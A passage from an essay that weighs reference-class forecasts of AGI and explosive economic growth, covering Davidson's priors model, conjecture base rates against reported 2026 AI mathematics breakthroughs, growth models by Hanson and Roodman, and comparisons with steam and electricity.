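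The second class limits how high the first-trial probability can plausibly be. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that might transform society. Assigning all of them the same high chance as AGI would imply that several would arrive in the next decade. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, and so capped the first-trial probability at 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 lowers the cap to 1/300.

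The third class quantifies a common reason for scepticism, that AGI would change too much to be realistic. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than transformative technologies in general, which are rare. To calculate this cap, Davidson assumes that there have been two such technologies in history and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress. Two cases are a very small sample, and Davidson allows that the true number with an impact comparable to AGI's may be zero.

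Only the fourth class has proper data, but Davidson trusts it least, doubting that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. The insurer faced a similar trade-off between relevance and data quality, because its closest matches had too few crashes to count. Davidson combined the classes by judgement and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300, "perhaps higher", but called all four arguments fairly weak.

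### The combined estimate

The final forecast is a weighted average. Davidson's central case initially gives 30% of the weight to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The weights then shift according to how likely the absence of AGI up to 2020 was under each option. An option that implied a high chance of AGI by then loses weight, and the option that AGI is impossible gains some.

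The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Pessimistic inputs, with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and no weight on computing power, give a 1% chance by 2036. Optimistic inputs, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and most of the weight on a start in 2000, give 18%.

Davidson also considered readers in 2021 who were sure AGI wouldn't arrive within five years. They could count the years to 2025 as failures in advance, which cuts the central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, so 4.6% is also roughly what the model implies today. But the model excludes the evidence that has changed most since 2021, so this figure is not the outside view's overall estimate as of late 2026.

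The model does refute the popular argument that AGI must be a long way off because researchers have failed for so long. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000, the 64 failed years up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only to 1/1064. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must have thought from the outset that it would probably take many centuries.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is that the model treats research as a series of lottery draws, when AGI had no real chance of arriving in 1957 because researchers had to make many other discoveries first. Davidson discusses this at length in a reply to Jeremy Strasser and Alan Hájek, two philosophers who reviewed the model. He simulated a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that version, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines.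 After about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, if both models give AGI the same chance of arriving in the first century.

That agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Suppose AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, and each has a 50% chance of success in its first year, the generous starting point in Laplace's rule. If one breakthrough remains in 2020 after 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three remain, the chance that all three happen by then is 0.8%. These figures are the same whether researchers have already made two other breakthroughs or 997, because independence rules out learning anything from past successes. Davidson points out that this is a strong assumption. People who disagree about AGI often disagree about what is still missing, and the model can't resolve that disagreement.

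Davidson thinks the same method would not give a decent chance of finding the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would differ. Alchemists started much earlier, no serious field is working on the problem today, and experts think it is impossible, whereas the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist. Davidson concedes that the estimate for AGI would barely change if the target were a slightly easier or harder kind of AI, because rough judgements about what AGI resembles are too coarse to reflect small differences in its definition. This is awkward because the definitions of AGI in use vary so much.

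Reviewers also suggested other reference classes, as one would expect if no single one is correct. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a friendly explanation of the model, notes that the results depend very heavily on the first-trial probability, and therefore on a subjective choice of classes. Davidson says much the same, and adds that someone could reasonably differ from these figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. The mathematics makes the consequences of a judgement clear, but the forecast still depends mostly on that judgement.

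Davidson suggested checking whether the method would have been well calibrated for technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter. In 2026, mathematics provided an unplanned test of one of the four reference classes.

### How long do famous conjectures last?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed but nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentions and recorded when mathematicians had proposed each one and when they had resolved it, if they had. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses these dates to estimate what share of conjectures remain open after a given number of years. It counts the years each unsolved conjecture has stayed open so far, using a method from medical statistics that does the same for patients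 who are still alive.

A curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. Half of all notable conjectures are resolved within 117 years, half of the rest in the next 117, and so on. Each open conjecture therefore has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, whether it was proposed last year or two centuries ago. This conflicts slightly with Davidson's use of the figure, since his model lowers the yearly chance with every failure. Applying the constant yearly rate to AGI would give it a 9% chance of arriving in the 16 years to 2036, instead of 6.4%.

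Bergal lists several reasons why the data may mislead. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make conjectures seem easier than they are. Hard problems may also become more famous, which would make conjectures seem harder than they are. Only a few conjectures have been open long enough to show what happens after the first few centuries.

### What happened in 2026

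In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in geometry. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that each settled or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The AI writer Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation of that solution could take several years.

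Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

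The results included a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are spaced. If the hypothesis is true, certain values, called zeros, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edge, but the model excluded them from a quarter of the strip.

That result took far more computation than most. An average result in the release used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

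On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed that the proof is correct. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he found a promising way to combine two ideas and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with one of OpenAI's October results and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November.

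### What forecasters had expected

Few people predicted this breakthrough. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a December 2024 survey when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd, a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1, although Todd had expected AI to master a hard mathematics benchmark sooner than most of the panel did. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

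Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved were too late, even after the October release. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 a month before Alpöge's announcement. The central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and 2035 in the final days before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't update old forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. When someone asked Claude for the chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

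For comparison, the right-hand column below gives forecasts based only on the 1 in 170 base rate. It assumes that all open Millennium problems are solved at that rate, and six of the seven were still open in 2024.

| Event | Forecast | Forecast from the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | Even chance by about 2054 (AI researchers) | Even chance by about 2044 that anyone solves one |
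| The same, by December 2027 | 7% (Todd) | About 10%, counting from December 2024 |
| Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 (Metaculus); 2050 (Tao) | Even chance by about 2143 |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days | 0.05% (Claude) | 0.06% |

The base rate does slightly better than the experts in the first two rows, partly because it covers solutions by anyone, not just by AI. For the Riemann hypothesis, it does much worse than Metaculus or Tao, who evidently accounted for recent progress, though not enough. Claude's answer is almost exactly the base rate. It doesn't account for the recent results or, as Mowshowitz notes, the possibility that somebody was asking because the proof already existed.

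Forecasts then swung the other way. Within a week of the announcement, traders on a betting market raised the probability they gave to someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction. The old base rate had been discredited and nothing had replaced it, so traders had little to base their estimates on.

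### Was the base rate wrong?

The 1 in 170 figure may have failed because it was never accurate, either because of the biases Bergal lists or because conjectures are easier than they look. Or it may have been accurate enough for human mathematicians, but stopped applying when AI started working on the problems.

The size of the jump supports the second explanation. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 problems annually. The October release contained about 234 full solutions, roughly ten years' worth. The comparison is loose, since most of the 4,000 problems are less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia and may ordinarily be solved faster. But 90 of the problems in the release were on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. At the old rate, mathematicians would solve about three of those 500 a year, or about nine if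 biases in the data had hidden a true rate three times as high.

Some people responded to the Riemann proof by suggesting that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. In one sense this is true of any problem solved early, and the objection is somewhat plausible for the October results. OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried, so the ones it solved may have been those that happened to suit a machine. The objection is less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that it was the problem most often cited over three decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepted that the hypothesis might have been easier than expected, but replied that radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier to find than expected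 too.

Using the base rate meant implicitly assuming that the process for resolving conjectures wouldn't change, but it did. The rate of 1 in 170 notable conjectures resolved per year described conjectures that a few thousand people worked on by hand. More data on old conjectures would have made that rate more precise, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict the change. To see it coming, a forecaster had to look at how quickly AI was improving at mathematics, which is the inside view.

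Counting effort instead of years might have helped. A famous conjecture may get a few serious attempts in a typical year, while OpenAI could pay for thousands at once. Perhaps the chance of success per attempt changed much less than the chance per year. No one has the data to check this, but Davidson's model similarly replaces calendar years with research or computing power.

### What the maths results mean for the other classes

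Forecasting AGI by replacing 1/170 with a rate taken from the autumn of 2026 would be premature, because one batch of solutions doesn't give a yearly rate and the remaining problems may be harder. Davidson also had good reason to call this class the least informative. Researchers can state a conjecture exactly and check a proof by computer, but they can't define AGI exactly or check by computer whether it has been achieved.

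The other three classes share the assumption that failed, however. Each describes research that humans did, and AI now does some of that research.

For the first class, ambitious technologies, the effect should vary by field. An AI system can try thousands of proofs and have a computer reject the bad ones in minutes, but a new drug still needs years of trials in patients. A median of 75 years may remain a fair guide for goals that depend on slow experiments. AI research lies somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but the largest are slow and expensive. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks AI research is close enough to mathematics that the best AI systems may be able to drive their own improvement within months. That goes well beyond what the proofs establish, because although better algorithms are easy to test, much of what people mean by AGI, such as running a company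 well, can't be checked by software the way Lean checks proofs.

The forecast from Davidson's model depends heavily on whether AI systems count as researchers. If they do, and the total amount of AI research ever done doubles every year from 2027 to 2036, each of those years would be equal to about 16 ordinary years of research. With the same first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 26%, compared with 5% under growth of 11% a year. The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody knows how to convert AI work into researcher-years. But the conversion rate now matters about as much as the first-trial probability, which was the most important input in 2021.

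The second reference class becomes much weaker evidence. Its cap came from Davidson's intuition in 2020 that the expected number of transformative technologies arriving in a decade was below 0.5. If AI speeds up research in many fields at once, several might arrive, and a model that predicted this would no longer be obviously wrong.

The third class holds up better because Davidson tied the chance of a transformative technology to the amount of technological progress in a year rather than to the year. If progress speeds up, the yearly chance can rise while the cap per unit of progress stays the same. How far it rises depends on whether AI can make technology as a whole advance much faster, and the main evidence for this comes from the history of economic growth.

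## Does the history of economic growth make an AI-driven acceleration plausible?

Economic history supports very different forecasts depending on how far back one looks. Output per person in the United States and other leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If that continues, people there will be about four times as rich in 2100 as they are now. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%, and the world economy would then double every 2.6 years.

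*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fit models to the longer record. The table shows what would happen if each pattern continued.

| Record | Pattern | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person in leading economies, past 150 years | Steady growth | About 2% a year until 2100 |
| World output since 10,000 BC | Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger | Infinite output in about 2047 (Roodman) |
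| World output since 2 million BC | Long steady periods separated by rare jumps | Output that doubles every week or two, perhaps within a century (Hanson) |

The records measure slightly different things, since world output also rises when population grows or poor countries catch up. But the choice of time period matters far more than this difference. Davidson would rely mostly on the short record for the next few years, because its data are better, and give the long record more weight for the distant future.

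### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky about reference classes, divides history into "modes" during which output doubled at a steady pace. In his preferred model, the foraging economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once the transition to it is complete. Output now doubles about every 15 years, which Hanson says is because the transition has been slow and is still under way.

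Each growth mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. A similar jump from a doubling time of 6.3 years would produce an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson estimates when this might happen by counting how many times output doubled in each growth mode. It doubled about nine times under foraging, about eight under farming, and more than nine under industry by the time he wrote. If industry were to last only as many doublings as the earlier two modes, the next mode should have arrived by 1996. Hanson also considers an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times. If industry lasts that many doublings, the date moves to 2072. Brain size isn't economic output, as he acknowledges, but a different way of counting the doublings under foraging and farming gives similar dates, 2067 and 2075.

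The forecast of how fast the economy would grow is no more reliable, because there have been so few transitions. Hanson also tried a model that splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps. It fits history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. If the next jump resembles the smallest one in this model, the economy will double every four years, growing about 19% a year, and if it resembles the largest, the economy will double in under three weeks.

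Hanson tested both models by using only data up to 1900 to forecast the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the model with the extra jump and 22-fold from his preferred model. These are respectable results, but industry was well established by 1900. Predicting that it would keep growing is easier than predicting, from the data available in 1700, that it would appear.

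The figures for foragers are especially weak. Hanson used two estimates of the early human population: 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), points out an apparent arithmetic error in the source of the later estimate. Multiplying the source's land area by its population density gives 9.65 million people, more than the 4 million thought to have been alive in 10,000 BC. The earlier estimate comes from genetic evidence and covers only the ancestors of modern people, so it may leave out others alive at the time. Steady growth over those two million years is therefore closer to an assumption of Hanson's than a finding.

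In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argued that only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could cause another jump, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He thought the most likely cause was computer simulations of human brains. The article opens with Hanson saying he expects such a jump within a couple of generations. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called that opening a bit too bold and said his draft had claimed only that a jump "may" come.

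### How Roodman's model reaches infinity

Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, does without separate modes. In his model, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. Leaving out random shocks and a small allowance for depreciation, the equation is:

increase in output per year = s × Y^(1 + B)

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, output grows by the same percentage every year. If B is positive, the power of Y is above one and the percentage rises with output. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC.

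With that value, each doubling of output takes only 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes ten years, the next takes 6.8 years and the one after that 4.7. The times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit within 32 years, so output would become infinite by then.

When Roodman's model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth reaching 30% by 2043. The model also puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at 1 in 10⁶⁹. That last figure isn't credible, and Roodman cautions that his estimates don't account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

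A similar equation has already failed to predict population growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated, evidently in jest, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman's projected date for infinite output has also moved later as he added data. His median was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. His curve implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and by almost 9% now. According to Davidson, it actually grew by about 3.5% a year in the two decades before 2021. Davidson's version of the model starts from this actual rate, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years.

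The model's smooth curve also fits poorly with the sudden rise of industry and the long period of steady growth that followed. When Roodman simulated thousands of possible futures for each date using only earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. Growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts.

The ancient data are poor, but errors that all run in the same direction would change Roodman's median date only slightly. He treats the population figure for 10,000 BC as uncertain by 100%, and assumes that everyone then lived on the equivalent of $400 a year. When he lowered or raised the whole series by its margin of error, the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. This test doesn't show whether growth was speeding up between 5000 BC and 1500 or was flat until industry arrived. Davidson's check suggested that it was speeding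 up before the industrial revolution, but a longer analysis by the researcher Ben Garfinkel reached a different conclusion.

Roodman thinks the model's prediction of infinite output shows that it stops being accurate at some point, because new ideas take time to spread and the Earth's resources are limited. When he added to the model a natural resource that economic activity depletes, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. It might grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

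### How AI could restore the old feedback

Davidson tries to explain why growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. The explanation starts with an unusual property of ideas, which Roodman illustrates with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output.

1. Over a generation, the economy doubles its labour, capital and skills. Twice as many workers in twice as many factories produce twice as much.
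2. It also doubles its technology. Every factory can use the same new ideas at once, so output doubles again, to four units.
3. The next generation has four times as much output to invest. It adds four units of each input instead of one, which triples them all, and output rises ninefold to 36.

For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880 this feedback broke down in the richest countries because families began having fewer children as they became wealthier, a change called the demographic transition. Higher output then made people richer without increasing the population, and growth settled at a steady rate.

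Some independent evidence suggests that larger populations produce more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by level of technology exactly matched their ranking by original population. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 120. But the regions differed in many other ways, and Davidson lists alternative explanations as a topic for further research.

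AI could restore the feedback if it could do people's work more cheaply than they can. Higher output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Davidson finds that many standard growth models, including some built to explain the steady growth since 1900, predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers this well. Without such AI, the models Davidson finds most plausible predict that growth will slow this century, because population growth is slowing and the number of researchers will rise less quickly. The same theory therefore supports either stagnation or explosive growth, and a forecaster can't choose between them without judging what AI will be able to do.

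Davidson gives more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time to drive explosive growth by 2100, and more than a one-in-three chance that growth above 30% a year would follow. Together these imply at least a 10% chance of such growth by 2100. Elsewhere in the same report, Davidson puts the chance at about 30%, so 10% is better read as a lower limit than as a best guess.

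### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

One common objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of researchers has had to grow exponentially just to keep growth steady, so perhaps AI researchers would soon run into the same difficulty. Davidson replies that the models already account for this. American data since 1930 suggest that each time technology doubles, a given research budget yields only an eighth as much new technology. In the illustrative model in Roodman's technical paper, growth still tends to explode unless each doubling cuts the yield to 1/512. That result assumes that labour grows with output, which AI would have to make possible.

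Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in the economy instantly and for free, but people have to do the remaining 10% at their old pace. If the economy needs all this work in fixed proportions, output can rise tenfold at most. If people still had to do half the work, output could only double. At 30% growth a year, a tenfold rise would take about nine years. Further growth would then depend on the tasks that people still do, which might include running slow physical experiments or caring for people who want a human carer.

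In reply, Davidson points out that businesses would have huge incentives to remove bottlenecks, that it would be enough for a single country to remove them, and that China has already grown by 10% a year. But China was catching up with richer countries by adopting methods that others had already developed. Davidson thinks the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth is below 50%, but admits having spent very little time on the question. The question deserves more time because the final estimate depends on the answer.

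### Is steady growth the right default?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, examines the feeling that transformative AI is too wild to expect. He suggests that this reaction usually reflects a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim seem very unlikely. Anyone making the claim then has to overcome that low starting probability with evidence.

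One starting point is that the world economy has grown steadily, by a few per cent a year, for two centuries. Transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more, and if that were coming, growth should already be speeding up. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. For later dates, he replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history, so the steady period may be a "blip".

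Another starting point is that only one of many centuries can be the most important. Karnofsky thinks this reasoning gives any particular century a chance of about 1 in 1,000, less than a hundredth of the 15–30% he gives this one. He narrows the gap by arguing that this century is already unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past 200 years than in all earlier history.

His reply is a good answer to someone who regards 2% growth as a law of nature. It is weaker as evidence for an acceleration, because the feedback that caused earlier accelerations has been broken since about 1880. The agreement between Karnofsky, Davidson and Roodman also does not count as three independent judgements, because they were colleagues and Karnofsky relies on reports by the other two.

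Even the recent record may not show steady percentage growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by roughly constant amounts. A rise from 100 to 102 in a year is 2% growth, but the same two-point rise is only 1% once productivity has reached 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports the same pattern across countries and finds that professional forecasts fit it too. If they are right, the default forecast is a gradual slowdown in percentage growth. Philippon also finds that the yearly increase stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so another step would have precedents, though none of them brought growth anywhere near 30%.

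### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the American public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

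The researchers also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports. Experts as a whole expected about 4% by 2050.

The economy would double between 2030 and 2050 if it grew 3.5% a year, and grow 190-fold at 30% a year. Davidson's scenario is more extreme than the survey's, because it involves machines that can replace workers almost completely, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in growth rates. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve, so their growth forecasts may not converge even if AI progresses faster. The respondents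 answered before AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in the second half of 2026. Knowing about those results might have led them to give the rapid scenario a higher probability, but not necessarily to expect more growth in that scenario.

When Davidson wrote his report, economic data showed few signs that growth was about to explode. He describes seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to American data up to 2014 to look for signs that computing would soon cause explosive growth. Five found none, and the other two suggested that it might come around 2100. Davidson is unsure how much warning such tests would give, and the data end years before today's AI systems appeared.

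Davidson's feedback can start only if AI's work raises output and some of the extra output pays for more AI. AI systems now produce many new ideas in mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't make factories or hospitals more productive. Several of the most important technologies took decades after their invention to raise output, which makes the lack of early signs in Nordhaus's data weaker evidence against an acceleration.

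## Is AI comparable to electricity and other general-purpose technologies?

Steam power, electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, meaning that each spread through most of the economy and prompted further inventions. Steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity noticeably. If AI resembles them, it may eventually matter a great deal, but its effects may barely appear in national statistics for many years. This reference class has better data than most others because economic historians have measured when each technology arrived and when output responded.

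It is less clear which technologies count as general-purpose. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, repeat a widely used definition with four parts: much room for improvement, a broad range of uses, use in many products and processes, and strong links with other technologies. AI seems to qualify, but economists have also proposed lasers, the waterwheel, flexible manufacturing and even chemical engineering. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. Forecasters who compare AI only with steam, electricity and computing will predict larger effects than those who use the longer list, since those three are famous partly because their effects were large.

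### Eighty years for steam, forty for electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam didn't supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to growth by combining two effects. Workers produced more because they had more engines and railways to work with, and the economy saved resources because steam power became cheaper.

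Using one horsepower for a year cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, at 1900 prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8% of national income. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of annual growth.

The table gives Crafts's totals for steam, along with American figures for computers, software and telecoms equipment that he took from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

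| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
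| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. Crafts puts the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, and the 2004 version of his paper places the peak of steam's contribution about a hundred years after the engine. Much of the delay came from the engines. High-pressure engines eventually cut the coal needed per horsepower by 60% compared with Watt's, but textile mills couldn't run them economically until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

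Computing added more to growth than steam ever did, and differences in how statisticians measure prices explain only about 0.2 percentage points of the gap. In the 1980s, economists wondered why the spread of computers hadn't shown up in productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the real puzzle may be why anyone expected such large gains so soon.

Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, had already compared computers with electricity to explain the disappointment. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. The gains came after the First World War. Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than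 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

### Rebuilding the factory

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines. Early adopters of electricity often added motors to this system, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The bigger gains came later, when every machine got its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings. They could arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant, and alter one department without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) considers the extra output from capital and labour more important than the energy saved.

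Owners had little reason to scrap a working factory to get these benefits, and many waited until they needed a new one. They also needed cheap electricity, which came only after political changes freed power companies from town governments and let them build large regional networks. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

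David and Wright don't think technology alone explains the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer, which suited electrified plants where one careless worker could disrupt the whole operation. Investment was also strong. If the surge needed all of these conditions at once, the 40-year delay was partly a coincidence and is a weak basis for predicting how long other technologies will take.

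A forecaster who uses the electricity comparison anyway has to choose a starting year for AI. If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a 40-year delay puts the productivity surge in 2062, and an 80-year delay puts it in 2102. If it starts with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the dates are 1996 and 2036.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and describe this as the median outcome.

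They divide progress into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, people and organisations adopt them, and work gradually changes to take advantage of them. Electric motors went through the same stages, and most of the delay came in the later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They regard this causal account, rather than any particular forecast, as the core of their thesis, and say that many readers find it almost tautological. This makes the thesis hard to test, since no laboratory achievement could count against it, though rapid change in ordinary workplaces could.

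By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were emphasising how fast AI is improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect its capabilities to keep rising quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They don't treat the length of this delay as fixed, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulation or regulatory reform could make trials faster. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

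In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the framework would hold even if AI improved itself. In a July 2026 talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said it is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI improving itself. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the new condition is a significant concession, because a forecaster can't tell from the history of steam and electricity whether such a discontinuity is coming.

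### What a dynamo couldn't do

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The most important difference is that earlier technologies didn't do research. Steam engines contributed to their own spread by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people had to invent every improvement to the boiler.

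In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting to expect rapid change. Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 477* that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. The year's mathematical proofs support that claim but don't show how soon the rest of the economy will change. Clark also acknowledges that he is helping to cause the events he describes.

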